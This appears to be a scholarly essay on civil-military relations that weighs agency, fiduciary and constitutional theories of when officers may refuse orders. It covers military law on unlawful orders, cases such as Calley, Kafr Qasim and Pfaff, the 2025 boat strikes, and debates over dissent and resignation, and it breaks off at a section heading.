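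Donnithorne also asks how coherent the policy was, meaning how clear, consistent and feasible. If civilians ask for the impossible and the military falls short, he asks, "is shirking a fair verdict?" It isn't, because an army told to hold a city with half the troops it needs may fail while doing everything it can. Golby accepts this as an important correction.

Donnithorne's theory does not count honest misreadings or impossible tasks as shirking. It gives little support to the claim that principled refusal isn't shirking, though, because by "principled" he means faithful to a service's culture. He assumes that the American military is never really concerned with "whether to comply, but rather how to do so", so his theory doesn't cover an officer who refuses to shoot prisoners. Golby thinks this assumption goes too far, since senior officers sometimes want to avoid missions they consider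 ill-advised.

Golby also objects that the principles may be bad ones. A service whose culture had come to excuse killing prisoners would still be full of principled agents in this sense. The evidence is also thin. Donnithorne studies the creation of the Rapid Deployment Joint Task Force and the passage of the Goldwater-Nichols Act, the 1986 law that shifted power from the services to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Both were disputes about new joint organisations, where one would expect the services to differ most, and both happened before that shift. Golby sees the two cases more as illustrations of the theory than as tests of it.

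### Serving the office

In his 2017 book, *Crisis, Agency, and Law in US Civil-Military Relations*, Maurer uses the legal meaning of "agent" rather than the economic one, in which an agent is someone with incentives of his own whom the principal has to watch. In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act on another's behalf and under that person's control, and who owes duties in return. The duties Maurer names are candour, loyalty, confidentiality and respect for the limits of one's authority.

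The chapter begins with the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. President Kennedy was deeply disappointed in his Joint Chiefs afterwards because he thought they had given the CIA's plan only a cursory review. The chiefs hadn't defied him, but they had arguably failed in candour and diligence as fiduciaries, people whom the law requires to put another's interests first.

The principal decides how much discretion an agent has, so a fiduciary general has no right to autonomy in operations. On this point Maurer is closer to Feaver than to Huntington. His *Exhibit A* compares civilian leaders who gave their generals very different amounts of freedom, starting with Jefferson Davis's overbearing treatment of Braxton Bragg and Robert E. Lee.

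Maurer disagrees with Feaver about whom the agent serves, arguing that the agent owes his duties to "the office, not the person". He compares the agent to a company's lawyer. Under Rule 1.13 of the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct, which Maurer reproduces, such a lawyer represents the organisation, even though he takes instructions from the people who run it. If he knows that one of them intends to break the law in a way that is likely to injure the organisation substantially, he must do what is reasonably necessary in the organisation's best interest, and he does not betray his client if this means opposing the chief executive.

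If a general stands in the same relation to the presidency, he serves his principal loyally by refusing a president's criminal order. The refusal isn't shirking even under Feaver's definition, if we treat the office rather than its holder as the principal. This is the most direct reply to the original complaint among the alternatives.

The comparison fails in three ways, though. A company's lawyer is trained to judge what is legal, whereas Maurer himself says the military is poorly equipped to draw legal conclusions. The lawyer can take his worries to the board of directors, but the military has no equivalent body above the president. Congress, the courts and the voters can restrain him, though seldom before the order takes effect. Finally, a company can hire a new lawyer if the first one withdraws, but a country has no such replacement for its army.

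Unlike generals, lawyers also have written rules on when they may go against a client's wishes. Maurer concludes that an officer who acted as a fiduciary and refused an apparently lawful order would still risk a criminal conviction. Maurer thinks the only plausible way to protect such an officer is for Congress to write the duties, including the duty to defy that Maurer proposes, into a statute as a safe harbour.

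### Who speaks for the constitution

Many officers go further and say that they serve the Constitution, or the people. The American officer's oath partly supports them. As the National Defense University reminds new generals and admirals, officers swear loyalty to the Constitution, and their oath, unlike that of enlisted soldiers, doesn't mention obeying orders. But the Constitution also makes the president commander-in-chief, which carries a presumption of obedience. An officer can't invoke the Constitution against the president as though the president's authority came from somewhere else. Joyner and Bracknell (2022), in *They Make You Take an Oath to the Constitution*, consider the oath central to healthy civil-military relations but "not enough".

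An officer who names the Constitution as his principal needs someone to interpret it, because a document can't answer his questions or tell him that he has misread it. This is not much of a problem if he is ordered to shoot prisoners, because legislatures and courts prohibited that long ago. But if the order is disputed, he still has to decide whose interpretation to follow. Maurer thinks it is futile to search the Constitution's roughly 4,400 words for a rule that would settle such a conflict.

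Recent practice is not encouraging. In the first week of June 2020, after the violent clearing of protesters from Lafayette Square, near the White House, twenty-two generals and admirals, nineteen of them retired, commented publicly. By Maurer's count, all of them criticised something and nearly all referred in some way to the Constitution. In May 2021, 124 retired officers published a letter that alleged fraud in the 2020 election and called public health measures an assault on constitutional rights. They too claimed to be defending the Constitution. The allegation of a stolen election was false, so the two groups were not equally right, but a citizen who knew only which principal each group claimed to serve could not have told them apart.

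Naming the people as the principal does not make refusal any easier to defend. Feaver and Kohn call the electorate the ultimate principal and conclude that officers should obey whoever the electorate chose. If a general claims to know the people's will better than their elected president does, only an election could test that claim.

Adding principals may also make the military harder to control. According to Harnly (2021), most scholars hold that the military gains autonomy when the president and Congress disagree, because it can play one off against the other. An officer could presumably gain even more autonomy by appealing to a principal that never speaks.

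Maurer's chapter *Boundaries, or a "Poverty of Useful and Unambiguous Authority"?* offers a more modest version of the idea. It borrows from the Steel Seizure case of 1952, in which Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised what he does and weakest when he acts against its will. It would follow that an officer has the least reason to defer when the president orders something that a statute forbids. Appealing to the Constitution as a higher principal is useful to the officer to the extent that someone else has already said what it requires, and in this case Congress has done so publicly.

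This still leaves cases in which the civilian is at fault and no one has spoken. The introduction to the essay collection *Military Politics* calls some of these "principal breach" and treats how officers should respond as an open question.

### In defence of the word

Defenders of agency theory can reply that "shirking" means only that the agent didn't do what the principal asked, whether or not he should have. A chemical company may record that a worker didn't follow an instruction to pour poison into a river, and readers of the record don't have to blame him. Feaver wanted to predict when civilians get what they ask for, and for that purpose a refusal counts as a failure whatever the reason.

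The defence succeeds as long as the theory is used only for prediction. But people also use it to decide how civilians should act, and its remedies for shirking are closer monitoring and punishment. A civilian who applied them to everything the theory calls shirking would punish the officer who spared the prisoners. The theory would lose almost nothing if the whole category were called "non-compliance" and "shirking" were kept for the part that civilians have good reason to deter.

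Some friction between officers and civilians is neither principled refusal nor shirking. In a 2022 open letter in War on the Rocks, former defence secretaries and chairmen of the Joint Chiefs wrote that the military reinforces civilian control when it asks for clarification, raises questions about side effects and proposes alternatives. Feaver would agree, since he counts advice as working rather than shirking.

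A better defence is that nobody can observe a motive, so if the law excused every refusal that came from a pure motive, every refuser would claim one. The colonel who stalls to save an aircraft will say that he is worried about the lives of its crews, and he may half believe it. Shanks Kaurin insists on professional norms in place of personal ones, but this does not help much. Maurer (2021), in *Paved with Good Intentions*, quotes the complaint that moving American forces out of the way, and so exposing others to more powerful neighbours, is "not consistent with who we are as a military force". The complaint appeals to professional values, but where to station troops is a policy question that belongs to civilians.

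Feaver avoids that problem by disregarding motive. But the two officers differ in ways that other people can check. One refused openly, while the other hid what he was doing and stood to gain from it. Most importantly, their orders were different, and a court can decide that shooting prisoners is a crime without knowing why the officer refused.

### Adding conscience and a court

The simple inequality from the agency model can show why this matters. In that version an officer shirks when his gain $b$ exceeds $p \times s$, the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. Now let $m$ be the value that an officer places on not taking part in a wrong, and let $q$ be the chance that a court later upholds his refusal, in which case he escapes punishment. A self-interested officer refuses when

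$$b > p \times s \times (1 - q)$$

and a principled officer refuses when

$$m > p \times s \times (1 - q)$$

The following numbers are invented. Let $b = 2$, $m = 6$, $p = 0.5$ and $s = 14$, so the expected punishment without legal protection is 7.

| Chance that a court upholds the refusal ($q$) | Expected punishment | Principled officer ($m = 6$) | Self-interested officer ($b = 2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
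| 0 | 7 | complies | complies |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | refuses | complies |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | refuses | refuses |

The principled officer starts to refuse once $q$ passes $1 - 6/7$, or about 0.14, while the self-interested officer starts to refuse once it passes $1 - 2/7$, or about 0.71.

Civilians could also separate the two officers by adjusting the punishment, but only because I assumed that the principled officer cares more about refusing than the colonel does. If they cut $s$ to 8 and leave $q$ at zero, the expected punishment is 4, and only the principled officer refuses. But punishment deters officers according to how strongly they want to refuse, whether or not their reasons are good. Suppose that the aircraft programme is worth 7 to the colonel, perhaps because its manufacturer will employ him when he retires. With $s = 13$ the expected punishment is 6.5, so the colonel defies his orders and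 the principled officer shoots the prisoners.

Legal protection can do better because $q$ varies with the order. No court will uphold a refusal to retire an aircraft, so $q$ is near zero and, with the original numbers, both officers comply. For an order to shoot prisoners, $q$ might be 0.9, and both refuse. This doesn't reveal which officer is principled, but the prisoners are just as safe if an officer refuses for selfish reasons.

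The middle row is less reassuring. An officer given a disputed order faces a $q$ of roughly 0.5, and at that value the arrangement selects for conviction rather than accuracy. If courts uphold half of such refusals, the conscientious officers who refuse will be wrong half the time.

Protection also affects whether an officer objects openly. An officer who stalls is less likely to be caught, so let $p$ be 0.15 for him, as in the earlier example. With $s = 14$, his expected punishment is 2.1, and a court can't protect him because he never said the order was illegal. When $q$ is zero, open refusal carries an expected punishment of 7, which is more than the principled officer will accept. If stalling keeps him out of the wrong equally well, he will stall. Open refusal has the lower expected punishment only when $q$ is above 0.7. A government that punishes every refusal alike therefore gives its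 most conscientious officers a reason to stall as the colonel did.

All this depends on the officer's estimate of $q$, since the court won't rule until long after he has decided. He is likely to ask a military lawyer. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding Military Lawyers* (2026) warns that politicised removals of senior officers have put significant strain on the American military's legal corps and its ability to give trusted, independent analysis. An officer who suspects that his lawyer is afraid to call an order illegal, or that the courts will defer to the president, will lower his estimate of $q$, even though the order is just as illegal. In the example, once his estimate falls below 0.14, the principled officer complies too.

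## What the law requires when an order is unlawful

In American military law, disobedience is a crime only if the order was lawful. Under Article 90 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a court-martial can punish anyone who "willfully disobeys a lawful command" of a superior commissioned officer, and in wartime the punishment can be death. An officer who refuses an order to shoot prisoners is therefore not guilty of disobedience, even though his refusal counts as shirking in agency theory. But he has to judge whether the order is lawful before any court does, and the penalties for judging wrongly are very uneven.

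### The right to refuse and the duty to refuse

The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a collection for lawyers who advise troops, sets out the penalties for disobedience. In peacetime, the maximum under Article 90 is five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge. Violating a general order can bring two years' confinement, and failing to obey most other orders can bring six months.

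The Manual for Courts-Martial, which contains the rules for military trials, also allows a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. A soldier disobeys such an order "at the subordinate's peril". The inference doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. A military judge decides whether the order was lawful. If it was, neither conscience nor religion excuses disobeying it.

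A sincere belief that an order is illegal does not alone excuse a soldier who disobeys it. Michael New, an American soldier, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia because he believed the order was illegal. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces ruled against him in 2001. The Army also court-martialled Terry Lakin, a doctor who refused to deploy because he doubted President Obama's birthplace. Lakin's case makes the rule easier to defend, because if an honest belief were enough, a false rumour about the president could excuse a soldier from going to war.

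The duty to refuse is narrower than the right. A soldier may refuse any order that a judge later finds unlawful. Under the Defense Department's Law of War Manual, he *must* refuse an order to violate the law of war only if it is clearly illegal or he knows it is illegal. The manual's examples are orders to fire on the shipwrecked and to kill defenceless people under a soldier's control. He doesn't have to check his superiors' orders for doubtful points of law. In *Huet-Vaughn* (1995), the appeals court limited the duty to cases where a soldier is ordered to commit a crime and the order is so far beyond the commander's power that nobody could rationally doubt it is unlawful.

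Maurer (2026) points out in *Congress Must Define 'Unlawful Order' Under Military Law* that the code does not define an unlawful order or make it an offence to obey one. Prosecutors must charge a soldier who carries out a criminal order with the act itself, such as murder.

The right to refuse doesn't include a right to intervene. Captain Lawrence Rockwood, who served in the American intervention in Haiti, disagreed with his commanders' decision not to inspect a prison immediately, so he went to inspect it himself. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1999. Rockwood had gone from refusal to resistance, and the two belong to the same category in agency theory but not in military law.

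### Calley and the person of ordinary sense

A soldier who obeys an unlawful order can plead that he was following orders. The leading American case on when this plea fails is *United States v. William L. Calley, Jr* (U.S. Court of Military Appeals, 1973). A court-martial had convicted Lieutenant Calley of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai. Calley said his captain had ordered him to kill everyone there, but the captain denied it.

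The trial judge told the court-martial that any order to kill unresisting people in American custody would have been illegal. He explained that a soldier is a reasoning agent who must respond "not as a machine, but as a person". Obedience would still excuse Calley unless he actually knew that the order was unlawful, or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it under the circumstances.

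Calley's lawyers wanted a more lenient test, under which he would be guilty only if someone of "the commonest understanding" would have recognised that the order was illegal. They argued that a soldier of less than ordinary understanding faced death for disobeying in wartime and an equally serious punishment for obeying. Chief Judge Darden dissented in *United States v. Calley* because he thought the ordinary test was too strict for combat, since it allowed courts to punish men whose training had inclined them not to challenge a superior. The majority answered that even the most ignorant man in the Army must be presumed to know that he could not kill these people.

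Darden was right that the test can be unfair, since nobody chooses to be less perceptive than average. But the two tests give different results only for orders that an ordinary soldier would recognize as unlawful and a less perceptive one would not. Even a less perceptive soldier would recognize that an order to shoot infants is unlawful.

The majority also wrote that a soldier in combat should not be criminally responsible for guessing wrong on a question about which there is considerable disagreement. Together with the rules on refusal, this produces the following results.

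| The order turns out to be | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Guilty, even if he honestly thought it unlawful |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Excused, unless he knew | Not guilty |
| Manifestly unlawful | Guilty of the crime he committed | Not guilty |

Suppose a soldier receives a disputed order and thinks there is an 80% chance that a judge would find it unlawful. If a conviction for disobedience would bring five years, his expected confinement if he refuses is $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ year. If he obeys, it is probably zero, because he doesn't know the order is unlawful and an ordinary person wouldn't either. Even at 95%, refusing carries three months of expected confinement, so a soldier who considers only his own legal risk will obey every disputed order.

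Rules that favor obedience make sense in combat, where hesitation can get people killed. But they also help a commander with bad intentions, who needs only to keep his orders arguably lawful.

Maurer wants Congress to define unlawful orders, including orders to break a law or treaty and orders beyond the issuer's authority. He would punish officers who issue such orders knowingly or recklessly. This is the most attractive part of his plan, because it puts the risk on the person with a legal staff. He would also make it an offence to neglect the duty to disobey, which is more dangerous because a soldier given a disputed order might face prosecution whether he obeyed or refused. Maurer would keep the presumption of lawfulness and the defence of obedience, which would reduce this danger but not remove it.

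### Article 33 of the Rome Statute

The International Criminal Court starts from the opposite presumption. Article 33 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, which *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* reproduces, provides that an order does *not* relieve a person of responsibility unless three conditions all hold:

1. He was under a legal obligation to obey.
2. He did not know that the order was unlawful.
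3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Under Article 33, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence is available mainly for war crimes.

The drafters disagreed about whether the defence should exist. According to Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, one camp held that orders could never excuse international crimes, though duress or a genuine mistake might. Another camp, led by the United States, worried about soldiers who had to judge an order in the confusion of combat. The treaty included a paragraph for each camp. The legal scholar Yoram Dinstein, whose views are discussed in Articles of War's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024), continued to defend the Nuremberg tribunal's "no defence" position. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, is more favourable to the defence and treats Article 33 as the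 mature form of a limited excuse. Vallini separates orders that guide a subordinate, who takes them as a sign of what he ought to do, from orders that coerce him. Either kind may make him less blameworthy for a crime, though neither makes the crime right.

The court first considered Article 33 in its judgment on Al Hassan, who had served the armed group Ansar Dine in Timbuktu. His lawyers had offered almost no support for the defence, and the judges could have stopped there, but they added that it covers only people who commit a crime themselves, not those who merely assist. Fin-Jasper Langmack, who wrote the symposium article, objects, rightly it seems, that those who assist may need the defence more. Someone who arranges supplies from a distant command centre may find it harder than the man who pulls the trigger to see that he is taking part in a crime.

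Another limit of Article 33 is that it sets out when judges should punish a soldier for obeying orders but doesn't protect him from his own army if he refuses.

### The black flag over Kafr Qasim

Israel's test comes from the killing of Arab villagers by border police on 29 October 1956. Israel had declared a curfew in Arab villages on the eve of the Sinai campaign. People from Kafr Qasim who had been working in the fields didn't know about it, and the police shot them when they came home half an hour after it was declared. Al-Monitor (2016) gives the death toll as 49, including women and children. JTA's *Military Tribunal Terms Shooting Order in Kfar Kassem Illegal* (1958) reported that a military tribunal found eight policemen guilty of killing 43 people and scathingly criticised the colonel whose order led to the shooting.

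Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that manifest illegality, as opposed to a formal or obscure defect, "must wave like a black flag over the given order". Ynetnews' *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'* quotes another phrase from the verdict, that the illegality "pierces the eye and revolts the heart". According to *Black flag at a crossroads*, a study of the trial, the case established the doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order in Israeli military law.

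Halevy's test needs no legal training, so a policeman at a roadblock can apply it. It works because he can see whom he is about to shoot. It works much less well if the order is illegal because it lacks authorisation, or if the person carrying it out sees only a shape on a screen. A soldier who has learned to despise the victims may also feel no revulsion, so a court can't rely on what the accused felt.

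### Major Pfaff's conscience

German law sorts orders more explicitly. Under section 11 of the Soldiers Act, a soldier must not obey an order if obeying would be a crime. He may refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose. Many other unlawful orders still bind him. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) used this category of unlawful but binding orders in *Strenger Verweis wegen Einfahrens* (2022), a case about driving into a closed part of a training area.

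The Act is also somewhat more lenient than American law toward a soldier who refuses an order by mistake. If he wrongly believes that the order violates human dignity or has no official purpose, he can escape responsibility, but only if he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have been expected to challenge the order through legal channels.

The Federal Administrative Court went further in June 2005, when it acquitted Major Florian Pfaff. *Von der Pflicht zum Frieden* (Narr, 2006) recounts that Pfaff had twice refused orders to work on military software in April 2003. His superior could not rule out that the software would support German involvement in the Iraq war. A lower military court had demoted Pfaff to captain, and both he and the armed forces' attorney, who wanted him expelled, had appealed.

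Schultz explains in *Was the War on Iraq Illegal?* that Article 4 of the German constitution makes freedom of conscience inviolable. Pfaff therefore had to show that his decision was serious, deep and absolutely binding on him, but not that it was correct. The judges nevertheless examined the war and found that neither the Security Council's resolutions nor the right of self-defence could justify it. They also had "grave concerns" about Germany's contribution, which included overflight rights and guarding American facilities. Schultz stresses that they dealt with the war's legality only in passing. The judgment therefore does not establish that a German soldier may refuse any order connected with an illegal war.

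The defence ministry read it as narrowly as possible. In internal guidance, which the Humanistische Union's *Ein Ministerium windet sich* quotes, the ministry aimed to minimise the effect of such decisions on military readiness while respecting freedom of conscience. It noted that no competent international body had made a binding finding against the war. A parliamentary paper from the Deutscher Bundestag (2006) quotes a further passage, in which the ministry claimed that even if the war was one of aggression, individual soldiers could not have relied on the criminal ban on preparing such a war.

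Feaver and Kohn would dislike the Pfaff judgment, because it lets each officer's conscience set a limit on obedience that nobody can predict. But the requirement that a decision of conscience be absolutely binding excludes some frivolous claims, and in Pfaff's case the state could presumably find another officer to work on the software. German courts also still punish refusal. In *Entfernung aus dem Dienstverhältnis* (2025), the Bundesverwaltungsgericht upheld the removal of a soldier who had repeatedly refused orders to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

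### Who decides a disputed order

A court usually rules after the soldier has acted, and American courts won't rule on some questions at all. In New's case, the military judge found the order about insignia lawful but declined to decide whether the president could constitutionally send troops to Macedonia, because that was a political question. The appeals court agreed. Pfaff's judges, by contrast, volunteered an opinion on the war.

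Huntington argues in *The Soldier and the State* that an officer may disobey if the statesman himself recognises that his order is illegal. If the statesman says the order is legal and the officer disagrees, the officer should look to the judiciary. If there is no time for that, he must study the law and decide for himself, but he owes the statesman's opinion a "considerable presumption of validity".

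A presumption can be overcome, and how strong it should be depends on how the statesman formed his opinion. Take an officer who starts out thinking that an order is as likely to be lawful as not. Suppose that government lawyers approve 95% of lawful orders and 20% of unlawful ones. After they approve this order, the chance that it is lawful rises to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.20} \approx 83\%$$

If the lawyers are afraid to say no and approve 90% of unlawful orders, their approval raises the chance that an order is lawful from 50% to only $0.95/(0.95+0.90)$, or about 51%. The numbers are invented, but they show that Huntington's presumption makes sense only if the statesman's lawyers can refuse him.

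President Trump's Executive Order 14215, signed in February 2025, reserves "authoritative interpretations of law" within the executive branch to the president and the attorney general, whose opinions bind employees in their official duties. Just Security's *The Crisis in Uniform* concludes that these two officials now decide what the law is for the armed forces.

The government has a reasonable argument for the order. Its stated purpose is to make agencies accountable to an elected president, and a government is hard to hold responsible when its departments follow contradictory readings of a statute. Just Security's conclusion also goes too far. The order refers to employees, and it is unclear whether that includes soldiers. A president also cannot change a statute by interpreting it. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court made a navy captain pay damages for seizing a ship on presidential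 instructions that exceeded what Congress had authorised.

The practical effect on military lawyers is more worrying, because a staff lawyer who disagrees with the attorney general now has a reason to keep quiet. The same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force, claiming they would be "roadblocks".

### The boat strikes

In September 2025 American forces destroyed a small boat in international waters. Russell's *Command and Consequence* reports that they killed eleven men whom officials described as drug traffickers and members of the gang Tren de Aragua. Maurer counts at least 35 such strikes in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific by the end of the year. The campaign continued into 2026, and by May the Pentagon's inspector general was planning to evaluate it.

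The government says the strikes are acts of war. President Trump relied on his authority as commander-in-chief, and his administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with cartels it had designated as terrorist organisations. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, supported the strikes in a classified opinion. It reportedly also concluded that the troops who took part would not be exposed to prosecution.

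Russell answers that smuggling drugs is a crime, not an armed attack. Congress has already provided for boarding, seizure, arrest and trial at sea, and it has never authorised killing suspects instead. If Russell is right, the president acted against the will of Congress, which is when his power is weakest. The disagreement depends on whether there was an armed conflict. If there was, the first strike could be an ordinary use of force, but otherwise it was very hard to distinguish from murder.

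Most outside experts sided with Russell, and Maurer knows of only one or two exceptions. But the drone operator who received the order had no obvious way of knowing this. Maurer considers the operator's position under the Manual for Courts-Martial. The order came through the chain of command, concerned a military mission, and didn't violate the operator's own rights. The operator could not have learned from the manual's account of a superior officer's orders that this one was unlawful. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful, especially after the Justice Department had approved it. A government opinion can therefore protect the people who carry out an order even if the opinion is wrong.

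Senior officers, by contrast, had lawyers. The top lawyer at Southern Command, which oversees operations in the region, reportedly warned before the first strike that the campaign might be illegal. The Pentagon denied that any lawyer with knowledge of the operations had raised such concerns. Southern Command's head, who according to Maurer had also expressed reservations, retired early. If the reports are accurate, the right person objected at the right time, but the objection had no effect.

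### The second strike

The legal question is much simpler for the men who survived the first attack. CNN and the Washington Post reported in November 2025 that Hegseth had given an order to "kill them all", and that a second missile had killed two survivors. The Law of War Manual uses firing on the shipwrecked as its example of a clearly illegal order. Killing the survivors would be unlawful with or without an armed conflict, because they were criminal suspects if there was no conflict and shipwrecked enemies protected by the law of war if there was. Maurer writes that if Hegseth gave the order, Admiral Frank Bradley, who directed the mission, should have disobeyed it.

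Hegseth denied giving the order. The White House said Bradley had acted within his authority and the law. Lawmakers who met Bradley in December said he had told them he received no such order. Bradley reportedly defended the second strike as an attack on the wreck and its remaining cargo. If so, he accepted the rule about the shipwrecked but disputed the facts. Maurer thinks the facts don't support this defence, because the two men were clearly not a threat.

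### The lawmakers' video

Ten days before those reports, six Democratic members of Congress with military or intelligence backgrounds published a video urging service members to disobey illegal orders. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, said, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders." President Trump accused the six of seditious conspiracy and treason, called for their arrest and later suggested their execution. His press secretary said afterwards that he had not meant what he wrote.

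The Pentagon gave a better reply. It reminded troops that they must obey lawful orders, that orders are presumed lawful, and that a soldier's personal philosophy does not excuse disobedience. All of this is correct, as was Kelly's remark about refusing. But the law is clear only about the easiest cases, and the lawmakers named no particular order in the video. A soldier who followed their advice and misjudged an order would have faced a court-martial, while the lawmakers would not.

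In January 2026 Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could have reduced his retired rank. A federal grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers in February, and two days later a federal judge blocked the action against Kelly on free-speech grounds. That ruling concerned what a retired officer may say in public, and the judge did not have to decide whether any order was unlawful.

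## Lawful orders that officers think immoral or dangerous to the constitution

In the summer of 2020, during unrest in American cities, President Trump considered invoking the Insurrection Act, which lets a president use the armed forces inside the United States. Senior officers resisted. According to Maurer, they feared that the administration's plans would violate the freedoms of assembly and expression that they had sworn to defend. But an order to deploy might well have been lawful, because the Act leaves much to the president's judgement. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a case about calling out the militia, the Supreme Court wrote that "the law does not provide for any appeal from the judgment of the President".

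Feaver and Kohn hold that an officer given such an order should advise against it, then obey. Other writers think this isn't enough when a lawful order is cruel or threatens the constitution. They disagree about whether the officer may refuse, resign, or only object in writing.

### Milburn's duty to disobey

Milburn (2010), then a serving Marine officer, took the most permissive view of refusal in *Breaking Ranks*. He argued that an officer must disobey even a lawful order if it is likely to harm the nation, the military or his subordinates and its likely benefits do not clearly outweigh the harm. This puts the burden of proof on the case for obeying. Suppose a raid will probably lead to ten deaths and save eleven lives. The benefit is greater than the harm, but not *clearly* greater, so on a literal reading the commander must refuse. Huntington's officer, who presumes that the statesman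 is right, would carry out the raid.

Milburn bases this duty partly on the officer's oath and partly on the services' codes of ethics, none of which lists obedience as a core value. More interestingly, he argues that elections, Congress and the courts, which normally correct bad policies, may act too late. If an officer is the only person who can prevent a calamity, Milburn thinks it makes little sense to tell him not to.

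Milburn's examples are weaker than his argument. One is the American decision in May 2003 to disband Iraq's security forces, which left thousands of armed young men with a grievance. He asks readers to assume that the decision was bad and that a reasonable person could have predicted its effects, but officers and civilians disagree about exactly these points when the order arrives. His other example is the detention of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The Supreme Court later found that the government had violated the Geneva Conventions there and had no constitutional authority to indefinitely suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge detention in court. If so, the policy was unlawful, and an officer could have refused to take part without relying on a duty to disobey *lawful* orders.

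Milburn also surveyed 20 senior officers at the Marine Corps War College, and all of them said they would disobey a lawful order in some circumstances. Their criteria seem to vary a great deal, though Milburn thought they varied little. One officer would disobey an order that made it impossible to look in the mirror afterwards. Another would disobey an order that would lead to mission failure, which amounts to rejecting the civilian right to be wrong.

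In *What Discord Follows* (2019), Cohn, Margulies and Robinson argue that Milburn treats three kinds of disobedience as one. First, an officer may depart from his instructions to achieve his commander's purpose, for instance by attacking the hill where the enemy actually is. Armies expect this. Second, he may refuse to do something that his conscience forbids. Most people accept this in some cases, though they disagree about which. Third, Milburn lets officers refuse because they think a policy is bad for the country. The example of the hill doesn't support this, because elected civilians decide what the purpose is. Cohn and colleagues ask how officers could judge whether a war is worth their lives without also deciding what the national interest is. Milburn says officers must rely on their oath and professional ethics rather than their politics, but that doesn't answer the question well,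 because two officers with the same oath can disagree about a war.

In *The Military Officer's Oath to Disobey Lawful but Unethical Orders*, Braver (2026) describes an influential view in the Army that officers should reject any order that is "illegal, unethical or immoral". He draws on six months of observation at a military college and on interviews with people who write Army doctrine. Braver thinks this view favours refusal too heavily and proposes a narrower test. Officers could refuse only orders that are "illegal or manifestly unethical", and they would have to report the refusal to their superiors immediately and risk punishment.

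The word "manifestly" does a lot of work, because a large policy passes through many hands. Suppose that a policy needs 20 commanders and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it unethical. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them refuses is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

If the stricter test cuts each commander's chance of error to 0.5%, the chance of at least one mistaken refusal falls to about 10%. These numbers are invented, but under Milburn's test most large policies, including good ones, would probably be refused by at least one commander.

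### A protected space for dissent

Don Snider, a political scientist who taught at West Point, argues in *Dissent, Resignation, and the Moral Agency of Senior Military Professionals* (2016) that senior officers always keep the moral agency to dissent from a civilian decision, even by resigning, because they are stewards of a profession that the American people trust. He had already written about trust in *Dissent and Strategic Leadership of the Military Professions*, after the "Revolt of the Generals" in 2006, when several retired generals publicly criticised Defense Secretary Rumsfeld. Snider thinks officers have a narrow "protected space" in which they can dissent without being insubordinate.

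Snider draws on the sociologist James Burk, who wrote of "responsible obedience". Scholars disagree about how much dissent Burk allows. In *Beyond the Resignation Debate* (Strategic Studies Quarterly, 2015), Golby reads him as ruling out both disobedience and resignation over an immoral order. On this reading, the military's protected discretion covers developing its expert knowledge and bringing it into the debate before civilians decide. Feaver, introducing the same issue of the journal, grouped Burk with Snider as a defender of resignation in limited circumstances. The passages Golby quotes support his own reading. In one, Burk writes that often no one can be sure whether the politician or the officer is right, but "in the end, someone must decide", and the Constitution contains the rules for who decides.

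James Dubik, a retired lieutenant general, relies on the individual's conscience instead. His example is General Harold Johnson, the Army's chief of staff during the Vietnam War, who considered resigning because he thought the president's policy was wasting lives. Dubik thinks Johnson would have been right to resign quietly, but criticises an alleged plan to hold a press conference immediately afterwards.

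Golby argues that this space for resignation "vanishes in practice". He doubts that a senior officer can resign quietly in the middle of a controversial war, because staff would leak the reason and the president's opponents in Congress would demand to know it. He also thinks "wasting lives" is too loose a standard. By that standard, any civilian who gives the military less than it asked for wastes some lives, so a general could resign over almost anything. If Snider wants the decision to rest on the profession's judgement rather than one person's conscience, Golby says, the logical result is disobedience by the whole officer corps, which is far worse than one resignation.

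The objection about wasted lives is the strongest of these. The one about the whole officer corps seems to go too far, since a doctor can refuse to give a treatment that medical ethics forbids, and the rest of the profession need not go on strike. Golby's doubts about quiet resignation are probably correct, but they are a reason not to resign only if publicity does serious damage.

He thinks it does, because, like Feaver and Kohn, he expects presidents to stop trusting generals who might resign. He cites surveys in which the share of veterans who thought a senior officer should resign in protest over an "unwise" order rose from 27% in 1999 to 59% in 2014. Snider and Dubik defend resignation only on narrow moral grounds, but most veterans in the 2014 survey endorsed it for ordinary bad policy, which makes the exception hard to keep narrow.

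Lee (2025), in *The Soldier in the Illiberal State is a Professional Dead End*, accepts that officers should disobey only unlawful orders, but she wants them to reconsider the norm against resigning publicly. Her concern is elected leaders who dismantle democracy by lawful steps. If the Pentagon hides what it is doing, a public resignation may be the only way for voters to find out, and an officer who stays silent may seem to agree. Lee concedes that public resignations seem to have little effect on public opinion. That weakens both her case and Golby's, because a resignation that barely moves the public can't put much pressure on a president.

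### Maurer's safe harbour

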